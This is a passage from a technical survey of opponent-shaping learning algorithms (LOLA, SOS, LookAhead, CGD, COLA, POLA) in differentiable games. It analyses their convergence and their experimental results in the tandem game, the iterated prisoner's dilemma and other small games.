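| LOLA with the restored term | 1.33 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Exact LOLA | 1.31 | 0.41 | 0.74 |

Every version of LOLA misses the equilibrium, so neither the Taylor expansion nor the anticipation term is the underlying cause. The anticipation term does make the result somewhat worse. When s is above 1, each rider expects the other to ease off, so each pushes harder.

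Each rider also pushes to make the other ease off. This works well against a naive opponent. At α = 0.1, s settles at 1.125, after which the LOLA player raises x by 0.025 each round and the naive player lowers y by the same amount. The LOLA player's loss falls by 0.05 per round indefinitely, and the naive player's rises by 0.05. When both riders use LOLA, neither gives way. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant", and Willi and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that it comes from each agent wrongly assuming the other is a naive learner.

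### LookAhead

Removing χ from the update leaves LookAhead,

ξ₀ = (I − αH_o)ξ,

which is zero whenever ξ is. For small α the matrix in brackets is invertible, so LookAhead has no resting points other than the game's own fixed points. Letcher and colleagues proved that it also converges locally: if players start close enough to a stable fixed point with an invertible game Hessian, and α is small enough, they reach it. Zhang and Lesser's earlier proof covered only games with two players and two actions, whereas this one covers any number of players and losses that need not be convex.

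The proof depends on how one update changes a small displacement from the fixed point. Naive learning multiplies the displacement by I − αH, and LookAhead multiplies it by I − α(I − αH_o)H. By Ostrowski's theorem, the displacement shrinks to zero over repeated updates if every eigenvalue of the multiplying matrix lies inside the unit circle. For small steps, this requires the eigenvalues of H, or of (I − αH_o)H, to have positive real parts. In the spiralling game, H has eigenvalues i and −i, whose real parts are zero, so naive learners spiral outward. The eigenvalues of (I − αH_o)H are α + i and α − i, so LookAhead spirals inward for any α below 1.

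The same thing happens in general. Write H_d for the diagonal blocks, so that

(I − αH_o)H = (I + αH_d)H − αH².

In a direction v where vᵀHv is positive, a small α does not prevent convergence. If vᵀHv is zero, H acts on v only through its antisymmetric part A, which rotates v. The last term then contributes −αvᵀH²v = α|Av|², which is positive because H is invertible, so looking ahead turns the rotation into a pull towards the fixed point. The factor I + αH_d complicates the argument, and Letcher and colleagues handle it with a change of coordinates.

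The theorem does not specify how small α must be. Letcher estimated a threshold numerically by generating a million random stable Hessians with up to 20 rows, built from numbers between −1 and 1. The largest α that kept the real parts positive had a median of 0.19 and a minimum of 0.03. These figures depend on the scale of the losses, so they are only a rough guide for other games.

LookAhead's weakness is that it mostly defects in the IPD. The simplified IPD used earlier to derive tit-for-tat shows why. In that game, player 2 benefits from cooperating once player 1's reciprocity r exceeds 1/2. The anticipation term makes player 1 cooperate more after cooperation and less after defection, each in proportion to α(1 − 2r). It therefore increases reciprocity at first but shrinks to zero at r = 1/2, the point where player 2 would begin to cooperate. The corresponding shaping term is 2α(2 − r),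 which is still 3α at that point.

### Stable Opponent Shaping

SOS keeps the shaping term but gives it a weight p between 0 and 1:

ξ_p = (I − αH_o)ξ − pαχ.

This is LookAhead at p = 0 and LOLA at p = 1. In code, a partial stop-gradient lets a fraction p of the derivative pass through the opponent's expected step. A constant p above zero would not solve the problem because it would still move the resting point. In the tandem game with α = 0.1, p = 0.5 moves it to s = 1.14. SOS therefore recomputes p at every step as the smaller of two numbers.

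The first, p₁, keeps the update from turning against LookAhead. If the shaping part −αχ has a non-negative inner product with ξ₀, then p₁ = 1. Otherwise

p₁ = min{1, a|ξ₀|² / (αχ · ξ₀)}

for a chosen constant a between 0 and 1. This leaves the inner product of ξ_p with ξ₀ at no less than (1 − a)|ξ₀|², so shaping can never fully cancel LookAhead's step. The players therefore cannot come to rest where only LOLA would.

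The second number, p₂, removes shaping near fixed points. It equals |ξ|² when the gradient's length |ξ| is below a threshold b between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 otherwise. With b = 0.1, p₂ drops abruptly from 1 to 0.01 as |ξ| falls below the threshold. Because b is fixed, rescaling the payoffs changes where this drop happens.

Suppose two SOS players start at LOLA's resting point in the tandem game, s = 4/3, with α = 0.1 and a = b = 0.5. Each entry of ξ₀ is 0.533 and the shaping part is −0.533, so the two cancel and LOLA does not move. In SOS, the first criterion gives p₁ = 0.5, and the gradient is too long for the second to apply. Each entry of ξ_p is then 0.267, so both players reduce their force by 0.027, and s begins to fall towards 1.

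Neither criterion prevents SOS from learning tit-for-tat. In the simplified IPD with all probabilities at one half, player 1's own gradient and the shaping term are orthogonal. Anticipation shifts the inner product slightly in favour of shaping, so p₁ = 1 and SOS takes the full LOLA step.

Letcher and colleagues proved three results for SOS, all for sufficiently small α and for any choice of a and b:

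- It converges locally to stable fixed points with an invertible game Hessian. Near such a point p equals |ξ|², which is so small that the update behaves like LookAhead.
- If it converges at all, it converges to a fixed point of the game. This follows from the first criterion.
- From a random start near a strict saddle, a fixed point where the game Hessian has an eigenvalue with negative real part, it has zero probability of converging to that saddle. This requires losses with continuous third derivatives.

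SOS needs the same second-order products as LOLA plus three inner products, so it adds almost nothing to the computing time.

### The experiments of 2018

Letcher and colleagues ran each method 300 times in the IPD with exact gradients and α = 1. LOLA and SOS mostly learned tit-for-tat, with average losses close to 1 per round. Naive learners, LookAhead and two stabilising methods described below mostly defected, with losses much closer to 2.

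In 300 runs of the tandem game at α = 0.1, SOS averaged a loss of 0 and LOLA averaged 4/9, matching the algebraic predictions. Hutter repeated the comparison in 2021 with exact LOLA and a version of SOS in which each player computes its own p. Two SOS learners again did better than two LOLA learners.

The third experiment trained generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. The real data came from a mixture of Gaussian distributions that formed several separate clusters. With naive learning, the generator covered only some of the clusters and jumped between them. SOS, LOLA and the two stabilising methods covered all the clusters within 8,000 iterations. LookAhead did too, but much more slowly. LOLA often drifted away from the correct distribution after 8,000 to 10,000 iterations, while SOS stayed there.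 One would expect this drift from a shaping term that does not vanish at the solution, but Letcher and colleagues report it only as an observation, without counting the runs in which it occurred.

### What SOS does not guarantee

The convergence theorem applies only to players who start near a stable fixed point, and it gives no bound on how near they must be. Players may diverge if they start elsewhere or if their look-ahead rate is high. In the tandem game, SOS moves away from the equilibria at any step size once the look-ahead rate exceeds 1/2.

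Neither of the first two test games meets the theorem's conditions. The tandem game's Hessian is singular because its equilibria form a line. In the IPD, tit-for-tat and constant defection correspond to infinite log-odds, so they are not fixed points in the theorem's sense. SOS's good results in these games are therefore experimental evidence that the proof does not guarantee.

The theorem also does not guarantee convergence to good fixed points rather than bad ones. Gradients become small near both mutual defection and mutual cooperation, so the second criterion can switch off shaping near mutual defection, where the players need it most. Letcher and colleagues set b to 0.1 in the IPD for this reason.

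Avoiding strict saddles can also be harmful. In the earlier game with L₁ = x²/2 + 2xy + 2y² and L₂ = y²/2 + 2xy + 2x², the losses equal (x + 2y)²/2 and (y + 2x)²/2, so the origin is the only point where both reach their minimum of zero. But the game Hessian has an eigenvalue of −1 there, which makes the origin a strict saddle. SOS therefore avoids the best outcome for both players. Letcher proved that naive learners in this game diverge to infinite losses from almost every starting point.

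The first criterion can also prevent useful threats. In Hutter's ultimatum game, a LOLA responder sometimes learns to reject uneven offers to get better ones. An SOS responder with its own p never learns to reject them, because it has only one parameter, so a positive inner product with LookAhead means moving in the same direction as LookAhead, which is always towards accepting.

SOS is also vulnerable to LOLA. When Hutter paired them in the tandem game, LOLA exploited SOS much as it exploits a naive player. Two developers choosing learning rules for their agents then face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would do better if both chose SOS than if both chose LOLA, but each does better with LOLA whatever the other chooses.

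### Stabilising the dynamics without shaping

The two stabilising methods in these experiments, consensus optimisation and symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA), also use the game Hessian, but their purpose is to make the players' joint motion converge.

| Method | Update direction | Second derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| LookAhead | (I − αH_o)ξ | Mixed blocks |
| Consensus optimisation | (I + γHᵀ)ξ | The whole game Hessian |
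| SGA | (I + λAᵀ)ξ | The antisymmetric part |
| LOLA | (I − αH_o)ξ − αχ | Mixed blocks, combined in χ with slopes in opponents' parameters |

Consensus optimisation adds the same penalty, |ξ|²/2 with weight γ, to every player's loss. The gradient of |ξ|²/2 is Hᵀξ, so each player reduces both its own loss and the length of the simultaneous gradient ξ. This stops the spiralling but can attract players to the wrong fixed point, since ξ is also zero at a maximum. For example, if both players have the loss −5(x² + y²), any γ above 0.1 draws them to the origin, where their losses are highest.

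SGA uses only the antisymmetric part A = (H − Hᵀ)/2, which causes the rotation. When A is zero, SGA is the same as naive learning. The original form of SGA sets the sign of λ so that the adjustment points towards stable fixed points and away from unstable ones. Letcher proved that both methods converge locally to stable fixed points in all differentiable games, for small enough α and, for SGA, small enough λ. In two-player zero-sum games, LOLA and SGA are identical up to the scaling of λ.

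In the simplified IPD, player 1's return contains the term 2y, its benefit from player 2's cooperation. Because this term depends only on player 2's parameter, deleting it would leave the updates of naive learning, LookAhead, consensus optimisation and SGA unchanged, even though player 1 would no longer have any reason to want player 2 to cooperate. LOLA's update would change, because χ contains the derivative of player 1's return with respect to y. This derivative also keeps χ from vanishing at an equilibrium. The stabilising methods cannot learn to elicit cooperation for its benefits, because those benefits do not enter their updates.

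In *A low-rank symplectic gradient adjustment method for computing Nash equilibria*, Vater, Foglia and colleagues (2025) derive explicit bounds on the parameters for which SGA converges, globally when the losses are quadratic and locally near suitable equilibria otherwise. They also show that a positive semi-definite Hessian does not by itself make SGA's update monotone, a property that many convergence proofs rely on. Their counterexample does not contradict Letcher's theorem, because its Hessian is singular at the equilibrium. They also note that competitive gradient descent reduces to LookAhead for small steps.

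Vater and colleagues also propose a version of SGA that reduces computation by estimating the mixed blocks from changes in successive gradients. It reached similar losses to SGA in less computing time on a small neural-network task. However, the SGA program in that comparison built the mixed blocks explicitly, which is unnecessary because SGA can use vector products instead. The new method also stores full matrices, which would take about 160 GB for two policies with 100,000 parameters each.

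### Shaping first, then converging

SOS sets the weight on the shaping term at each step. A simpler option is to shape early in training and stop later. Letcher considered this in 2018 but rejected it because any schedule would be arbitrary. A schedule might end shaping too soon or delay convergence, and it could not raise the weight again if the players needed more shaping.

Shaping early is useful because the shaping term affects which equilibrium the players reach. Letcher built a game with two stable fixed points, one giving each player a loss of −3.86 and the other a loss of 0.09. From random starts, LOLA reached the lower-loss point in all 300 runs, while naive learning, SGA and consensus optimisation each did so in about half.

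*Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* develops this idea into a convergence result for Meta-MAPG, a method that differentiates through several future updates of both the agent and its opponents. The term that accounts for the opponents' learning may be nonzero at a Nash equilibrium. When given a small weight λ, this term shifts the fixed point by an amount proportional to λ. Under an alignment condition, it also enlarges the region from which the players provably converge. Once they are inside the original equilibrium's region of convergence, reducing λ to zero restores ordinary policy gradients and their local convergence guarantee.

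The alignment condition requires the correction to strengthen the pull towards the equilibrium. In the tandem game, LOLA's shaping term weakens that pull, so the factor per round rises from 0.68 under LookAhead to 0.76 under LOLA.

The experiments give clearer evidence that shaping affects which equilibrium players reach than that shaping needs to stop. In the stag hunt, 27.0% of starting points led to cooperation with ordinary policy gradients and 42.6% with the full method. In the IPD, 8% of runs ended in cooperation with ordinary gradients, 32% with only the correction for opponents' learning, and 37% with the full method. Stopping the correction partway through the stag hunt made almost no difference, with 34 of 80 runs ending in cooperation, compared with 33 when it stayed on.

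With neural networks, the approach did not work reliably. In a cooperative cooking game, none of the 25 runs that switched to ordinary gradients at a fixed time learned the task, and in a neural version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, every method ended in defection. The guarantee applies only if the players are already in the right region when shaping stops, and a fixed schedule cannot ensure that.

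## When both players look ahead: higher-order and consistent LOLA

SOS keeps a LOLA agent's forecast of its opponent's step but limits how strongly the agent acts on it. When both players use LOLA, the forecast is wrong because each expects the other to take a naive step. Suppose two LOLA riders in the tandem game are at an equilibrium, x + y = 1, with α = 0.1. Each expects the other's force to stay the same, but both increase their force by 0.04. If LOLA agents leave equilibria because their forecasts are wrong, better forecasts should keep them at equilibria.

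### Higher-order LOLA

Foerster and colleagues considered an agent that expects its opponent to take a LOLA step instead of a naive one. Willi and colleagues extended the idea to any number of levels. Let hᵢⁿ be player i's step at order n, with α as both step size and look-ahead rate. Order 0 is the naive step, −α∇ᵢLᵢ, and each further order forecasts the order below it:

h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α ∇₁[L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ)]

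h₂ⁿ⁺¹ = −α ∇₂[L₂(θ₁ + h₁ⁿ, θ₂)]

Order 1 is exact LOLA. Because each order differentiates the update step of the order below, order n needs derivatives up to order n + 1. A second-order agent models a LOLA opponent correctly, but two second-order agents again model each other incorrectly.

### Does a higher order pay?

If second-order agents could exploit LOLA agents, and third-order agents could exploit them in turn, developers would have a reason to keep adding levels. Foerster and colleagues tested the first step of such an arms race in the IPD, with exact derivatives. The table adds the second-order agent to the earlier comparison of naive learners and LOLA. It gives average rewards per round, with the learner's own reward first:

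| Learner | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46, −1.46 | −1.17, −1.14 |

LOLA earned the most against both opponents, so a player in a LOLA pair would earn less by switching to either of the other rules. Against a LOLA opponent, the second-order agent earned less than a LOLA agent did, even though only the second-order agent had the right kind of model of its opponent. Predicting the next step accurately is evidently not enough to predict where learning will end.

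This is weak evidence against an arms race. Foerster and colleagues did not pair two second-order agents, so such a pair might be stable too. They used one game and one step size, and reported no spread for these rewards. They also compared only rules that follow local gradients, and expected that an adversary using a wider search might find a way to exploit LOLA. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) confirmed this in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. Their agent, M-FOS, learns by trial and error how to steer an opponent over 100 of the opponent's updates, and it learned to exploit LOLA when trained against it. In the 2026 tournament by Lee and colleagues, an M-FOS agent trained only against naive learners had a much smaller advantage over a LOLA agent that used a fitted opponent model. M-FOS earned 1.66 per round and LOLA earned 1.53, while mutual cooperation would have given each of them 3.

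Developers can also escalate by raising the look-ahead rate η. In Hutter's game of Chicken, a LOLA learner with η = 3 exploited one with η = 1, but raising η to 10 backfired. That learner averaged 0.0 points against η = 1 and 1.0 against η = 3, while its opponents got more than 39. Two learners with η = 3 averaged 21.2 each, barely more than the 20 that two naive learners average.

### When the recursion converges

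If the steps converge as the order increases, their limit is infinite-order LOLA. Willi and colleagues proved that two agents using this limit predict each other's steps correctly, provided the derivatives of the steps also converge.

The steps need not converge, even in the tandem game. Let s = x + y and α = 1. Each player's naive step is 2 − 2s, which one can write as 4 − 2(1 + s). Now suppose that at some order both steps have the form k − 2(1 + s). Player 1 then expects the sum of forces after player 2's step to be

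s + k − 2(1 + s) = k − 2 − s,

so its own step at the next order is

−∇₁[(k − 2 − s)² − 2x] = 2k − 2(1 + s).

Each order doubles k, and the step at order n is

2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y).

At an equilibrium, where s = 1, a naive rider does not move. A LOLA rider increases its force by 4, a second-order rider by 12 and a third-order rider by 28.

Smaller rates avoid this. At any α, the steps in this game have the form a·s + c, and the recursion replaces u = 1 + a with 1 − 2αu². Starting from naive learning, this sequence converges if α is below 3/8. Willi and colleagues' measurements of consistency error fit this threshold. This error is the gap between the step an agent takes and the step it would take if it correctly expected the opponent to use the same rule. At a rate of 0.3, the error fell from 2.61 for LOLA to 0.66 at order 6. At 0.5, it barely changed, from 12.81 to 12.35.

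### Competitive gradient descent

A closed formula for the infinite-order update would make the recursion unnecessary, and for three years the literature appeared to contain one. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, started from the fact that an ordinary gradient step minimises a linear approximation of the loss plus a penalty on the step's length. With two players, a linear approximation leaves out their interaction, so they added the simplest term that contains both steps. If the players take steps d₁ and d₂, player 1's approximate loss is

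d₁ · ∇₁L₁ + d₂ · ∇₂L₁ + d₁ · (∇₁₂L₁)d₂ + |d₁|²/(2α),

and player 2's has the same form. Competitive gradient descent (CGD) moves both players to the Nash equilibrium of this small game:

(d₁, d₂) = −α(I + αH_o)⁻¹ξ.

For small α, the inverse matrix expands into the series I − αH_o + α²H_o² − …. The first term alone gives naive learning, and each further term adds another level of reasoning about the other player. Schäfer and Anandkumar stated that the first two terms give LOLA and that the full series recovers higher-order LOLA. If so, CGD would be infinite-order LOLA.

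Willi and colleagues proved that it is not. The first two terms give (I − αH_o)ξ, which is LookAhead, and the full series gives higher-order LookAhead. The reason lies in the term d₂ · ∇₂L₁ in player 1's approximate loss, which is the first-order effect of player 2's step on that loss. At a Nash equilibrium each player takes the other's step as given, so this term is constant and doesn't affect player 1's choice of d₁. CGD players therefore anticipate each other's steps at every level but don't try to influence them.

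The claim about the first two terms does hold in zero-sum games for LOLA as first published, because anticipation and shaping are the same there. Schäfer and Anandkumar compared update rules in zero-sum games, where the difference would not have appeared.

CGD has no shaping term, so it shares LookAhead's strengths and weaknesses, but it works with much larger steps. In the tandem game, each CGD rider moves by −2α(s − 1)/(1 + 2α), so the riders converge to the equilibria at any α. In a spiralling game with losses 6xy and −6xy and a step size of 0.2, Schäfer and Anandkumar found that CGD converged, while every other method they tried, including LookAhead, diverged. In the IPD, however, Willi and colleagues found that CGD learned to defect even at a learning rate of 1.

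With an iterative solver, CGD can use matrix-vector products instead of building and inverting the matrix, and few products are needed when the players interact weakly. For games that are not zero-sum, Schäfer and Anandkumar recommend more general solvers, because the matrix loses the structure that the fastest solvers rely on.

### Learning a consistent update

Willi and colleagues' own method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), skips the recursion and looks directly for a pair of update functions that forecast each other correctly. The functions f₁ and f₂ take both players' parameters and return each player's step. They are consistent if, for all parameters,

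f₁ = −α ∇₁[L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)]

f₂ = −α ∇₂[L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)].

Each player's step is then the LOLA step against the step the other really takes. COLA represents f₁ and f₂ as small neural networks and trains them before the players start to learn:

1. Draw values of θ₁ and θ₂ at random from a chosen region.
2. Compute the difference between the two sides of each equation.
3. Change the networks' weights to reduce the total difference, and repeat until it stops falling.

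The players then add the networks' outputs to their policy parameters. The equations contain only first derivatives of the losses and networks, and training requires differentiating once more, so COLA never uses derivatives above second order.

COLA must be trained separately for each game and look-ahead rate, and the training needs access to both players' losses. Its networks must also be accurate across the whole region of policy parameters. For policies given by log-odds, Willi and colleagues sampled each parameter between −7 and 7, which covers probabilities from about 0.001 to 0.999. Two memory-one policies in the IPD have ten parameters between them, but two neural-network policies could easily have 200,000, far too many to cover by random sampling. Willi and colleagues left larger games and games with more than two players to future work.

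Consistency is also a property of the pair. A COLA agent that meets a naive learner has a false model of its opponent. Even two COLA agents could disagree, because the equations can have several solutions. In the tandem game at α = 1, both of these work:

f₁ = f₂ = −(x + y − 2)/2

f₁ = f₂ = −2(x + y + 1).

The first solution brings the riders to rest at x + y = 2. The second has its resting point at x + y = −1, but the riders' distance from that point triples every round. In practice, separate training runs on the same game produced nearly the same update functions, both in the tandem game and in matching pennies. It is still unknown whether the equations have a solution in every game.

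### How consistent the learned updates are

Willi and colleagues compared COLA's consistency error with that of higher-order LOLA, which they ran at order 6 in the tandem game and order 4 in the other games. Their versions of matching pennies, Ultimatum and Chicken each last one round.

| Game | Look-ahead rate | Higher-order LOLA | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
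| Tandem | 1 | 131,072 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Matching pennies | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Matching pennies | 10 | 6.56 | 0.002 |
| Ultimatum | 0.1 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ultimatum | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Chicken | 0.01 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0005 |
| Chicken | 1 | 46,637 | 0.01 |
| IPD | 0.03 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.16 |
| IPD | 1 | 381 | 1.06 |

At high rates, the recursion breaks down, but COLA still finds nearly consistent updates in every game except the IPD. At low rates, the recursion is more accurate in every game except the tandem game, presumably because COLA's networks only approximate a solution. COLA's updates are not consistent in the IPD, the most important test game. At a rate of 0.03, its error there was about 80 times ordinary LOLA's error of 0.002.

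### What consistent learners do

Consistency helps most clearly in the spiralling game with L₁ = xy and L₂ = −xy. Willi and colleagues proved that LOLA and SOS diverge there at every rate above 1, from any starting point except the origin. The only linear solution of the consistency equations is

f₁ = −α(y + 2αx)/(1 + 2α²)

f₂ = −α(−x + 2αy)/(1 + 2α²),

and it converges at every rate. The following table gives the factor by which one round multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium, calculated from the update formulas:

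| Rate α | LookAhead | LOLA with the restored term | CGD | Consistent update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.971 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 13 | 53 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

At low rates the consistent update is no faster than LOLA, but at high rates it doesn't overshoot, because the denominator grows along with the corrections. High rates also favored COLA in matching pennies. At a rate of 10, LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge, while COLA converged faster than it did at lower rates. More consistent update functions also tended to give steadier losses there.

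In the Ultimatum game, at a rate of 0.2, every method reached the uneven split. At high rates, only COLA reliably reached the even split, while LOLA, SOS and CGD did not. Willi and colleagues consider this result socially desirable. The even split is fairer, but the players share 10 dollars either way, so the responder's gain is the proposer's loss.

In their version of Chicken, each player loses 100 in a crash, whereas a player who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1. At a rate of 0.5, Taylor LOLA and SOS crashed, while COLA, CGD, exact LOLA and fourth-order LOLA swerved. Consistency does not seem to explain this, since SOS crashed with a consistency error of 475, while CGD and fourth-order LOLA swerved with errors of 2,330 and 4,320. Exact LOLA also swerved, even though it uses the same naive model of its opponent as Taylor LOLA, so in this game the linear approximation did more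 harm than the inaccurate opponent model.

In the IPD, all the methods defected at a rate of 0.03. At a rate of 1, fourth-order LOLA diverged, and COLA came close to the best possible total payoff with a noisy policy that resembled tit-for-tat. Ordinary LOLA learned tit-for-tat more cleanly at the same rate. A high total payoff between two COLA agents doesn't show that either could resist an opponent that defects, and the noise in their policy is a reason to doubt it. COLA's updates were also far from consistent here, so the experiment doesn't show whether consistent agents would reciprocate.

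### Why consistent agents still leave equilibria

Letcher's thesis suggested that inconsistency caused LOLA's failure in the tandem game, but Willi and colleagues showed that players using consistent LOLA also leave the equilibria.

The consistency equations show why. Suppose that both players' updates are zero at a stable fixed point. Player 1's own gradient is also zero there, so the first equation reduces to

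(∇₁f₂)ᵀ ∇₂L₁ = 0.

The first factor is how player 2's update responds to player 1's parameters, and the second is how player 1's loss changes with player 2's parameters. In the tandem game the second factor is 2 at every equilibrium, because each rider would benefit if the other eased off. The players can therefore stay at an equilibrium only if player 2's update does not respond to player 1's parameters. If player 2 eases off when player 1 pushes, player 1 has a reason to push, and predicting player 2's response correctly does not remove that reason.

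Willi and colleagues proved that no linear consistent update in this game preserves more than one of the equilibria, at any look-ahead rate. At α = 1, the second solution above preserves none of them, since it moves both players by −4 at each equilibrium. The first solution moves them by 0.5. The networks that Willi and colleagues trained also settled away from the equilibria, close to where eighth-order LOLA settled.

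The false forecast does affect how much the riders lose. For infinite-order LOLA, the tandem algebra gives a resting point at

x + y = (1 + √(1 + 8α))/2,

where the average loss is exactly 2α. At α = 0.1, that is 0.20, compared with 0.41 for two exact LOLA riders and zero at the equilibria. The loss doesn't fall steadily on the way to this limit. It is 0.14 at order 2 and 0.23 at order 3, so two second-order riders, who are wrong about each other, do better than two riders who are right.

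## Dependence on how policies are parameterised: proximal LOLA

COLA makes two agents' forecasts agree, but both agents still move by gradient steps in their parameters. The same step can change behaviour a lot or a little, depending on how the parameters determine the action probabilities. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* showed that the choice of parameterisation can decide whether LOLA agents learn to reciprocate or to defect. Its remedy, proximal LOLA (POLA), limits the change in a policy's action probabilities instead of the change in its parameters.

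### Equal steps, unequal changes in behaviour

The function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns log-odds z into a probability. A player could cooperate with probability sigmoid(θ) or sigmoid(2θ). Both forms can express any probability strictly between 0 and 1, and both give one half at θ = 0.

Suppose the player's return has slope g with respect to the log-odds. If the policy is sigmoid(θ), a gradient step with step size η moves the log-odds by ηg. If it is sigmoid(2θ), the slope with respect to θ is 2g, so the same step size moves θ by 2ηg and the log-odds by 4ηg.

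A LOLA agent facing an opponent that uses sigmoid(2θ) therefore forecasts a step four times as long, and its anticipation and shaping terms quadruple. In the simplified IPD used earlier to derive tit-for-tat, player 2's parameter was its probability of cooperating, and player 1 started to cooperate more after cooperation if η exceeded 1/8. That threshold rises to 2 if player 2 uses sigmoid(θ), and to 1/2 if it uses sigmoid(2θ). At η = 1, player 1 therefore starts to cooperate more after cooperation against the sigmoid(2θ) opponent and less against the sigmoid(θ) opponent, although the two opponents behave identically.

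Adjusting η can compensate for a uniform rescaling like this one, but not for a transformation that mixes parameters. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* gives an example for memory-one policies. The log-odds of cooperating after CD, when the player cooperated and the other defected, remain θ_CD. In every other situation s, the log-odds become θ_s − 2θ_CD. This form can still express every memory-one policy. Let g_s be the slope of the agent's objective in the log-odds for situation s, and let G be the sum of these slopes over the four situations other than CD. One gradient step then moves the log-odds by

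η(g_CD − 2G) after CD

η(g_s − 2g_CD + 4G) in each other situation.

If G is strongly negative, the agent cooperates more after the other player has exploited it and less in every other situation. LOLA agents with this parameterisation learned such a policy in the standard IPD, cooperating 96% of the time after CD and almost never otherwise.

Neural networks have the same problem even without deliberate mixing. In the paper's experiment, two networks of the same architecture started with different weights but the same policy. After a single LOLA update, their policies differed widely.

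### Penalising changes in the policy

Like competitive gradient descent, POLA starts from the view of a gradient step as minimising a linearised loss plus a penalty on the step's length. It keeps the full loss and replaces the penalty with a divergence D between the old and new policies. The paper uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in a single situation is

Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π′(a)],

summed over the actions a, where π is the old policy and π′ the new one. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they move apart. D is its average over situations.

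For example, suppose a player cooperates half the time and its return rises by 0.4 per unit of its probability of cooperating. The table shows its new probability after a gradient step with η = 1, and after the step that maximises the return minus 4D:

| | sigmoid(θ) | sigmoid(2θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | 0.525 | 0.599 |
| Proximal step | 0.525 | 0.525 |

Replacing sigmoid(θ) with sigmoid(2θ) doubles the slope of the return in θ and, for small changes in θ, quadruples the penalty. The best step in θ is therefore half as long, so it changes the log-odds by the same amount.

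Ideal POLA applies this idea to both players. For any candidate parameters θ₁′ of its own, player 1 expects player 2 to move to

θ₂⁺(θ₁′) = argmin over θ₂′ of L₂(θ₁′, θ₂′) + β_in D(π₂, π₂′),

and player 1 moves to

argmin over θ₁′ of L₁(θ₁′, θ₂⁺(θ₁′)) + β_out D(π₁, π₁′).

Here π₁ and π₂ are the current policies, and π₁′ and π₂′ are the policies that the candidate parameters produce. The weights β_in and β_out control how far each player moves. Using linear approximations of both objectives and penalising squared distances in the parameters recovers exact LOLA.

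Every term in these two problems depends on the parameters only through the policies they produce. Changing the parameterisation therefore leaves each policy's score unchanged, so the same policy is optimal. The paper proves this assuming that each problem has a unique solution. Networks violate that assumption, because many sets of weights give the same policy, but the result still holds if all the optimal weights produce the same behaviour. The result also covers only parameterisations that can express the same policies, so a network too small to represent tit-for-tat can't learn it with POLA.

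### Practical versions

Solving these nested problems exactly is usually infeasible, so practical versions approximate them with repeated gradient steps, using inner steps to update the opponent's predicted policy and outer steps to update the agent's own.

| Version | Returns | Inner steps | Outer steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer POLA | Exact | 1, without a penalty | Until the policy stops changing |
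| Version for testing opponent models | Exact | 100–200 | 1 |
| POLA-DiCE | Sampled | 2 | 200 |
| POLA-DiCE with a fitted opponent model, Coin Game | Sampled | 4 | 200 |

Outer POLA treats only the agent's own step as a proximal problem. It still predicts the opponent's update with a naive gradient step, so it remains sensitive to the opponent's parameterisation. Every outer step recomputes this prediction and differentiates through it, which takes about as much computation as a whole LOLA update. Lee and colleagues' 2026 implementation allowed up to 5,000 outer steps per update. The penalty gives equal weight to all five situations of a memory-one policy.

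POLA-DiCE estimates both objectives from sampled play and averages the penalty over the situations that occur in that play. With one outer step and no penalties, it is the same as LOLA-DiCE. With 2 inner steps, each outer step takes three batches of episodes, so a full update with 200 outer steps takes 600 batches, or 1.2 million episodes at 2,000 per batch.

Two inner steps are too few to make the forecast invariant to parameterisation. The divergence has zero slope where the old and new policies coincide, so the first inner step is an ordinary gradient step and the penalty affects only the second. Even so, the paper found additional outer steps more useful than additional inner ones. This is probably because the forecast step usually points towards defection in every situation, whatever the parameterisation, while the agent has to find reciprocity through the second derivatives in its update.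 The paper explains LOLA's success with neural-network models of the opponent in the same way.

Invariance helps most when an agent has to fit a model of its opponent. In the earlier test with perfectly accurate opponent models, LOLA agents mostly defected when the model mixed the log-odds. With the same kind of model, POLA agents cooperated with probability 1.00 after mutual cooperation and 0.02 after CD.

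POLA-DiCE could sample fewer episodes by reusing them. The paper describes a variant that takes several inner steps on one batch by reweighting the actions. Agents learned reciprocity significantly less consistently when the outer steps also reused batches.

### The memory-one IPD

The first experiment varied how much the players gain from cooperating. Each cooperator puts 1 into a pot, which the game multiplies by a factor f and splits equally between the two players. This is a prisoner's dilemma for f between 1 and 2, and f = 4/3 gives the standard payoffs up to rescaling. Ignoring discounting, cooperating is worthwhile only against an opponent whose reciprocity exceeds (2 − f)/f. This threshold is 0.82 at f = 1.1, 0.5 at f = 4/3 and 0.25 at f = 1.6.

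Both players used ordinary log-odds, neural networks or the mixed log-odds described above, and started with policies close to random. The paper tuned each method separately and ran it 20 times per condition. At f = 4/3, the average probabilities of cooperating were as follows:

| Method and parameterisation | Opening | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, log-odds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
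| LOLA, network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, mixed log-odds | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
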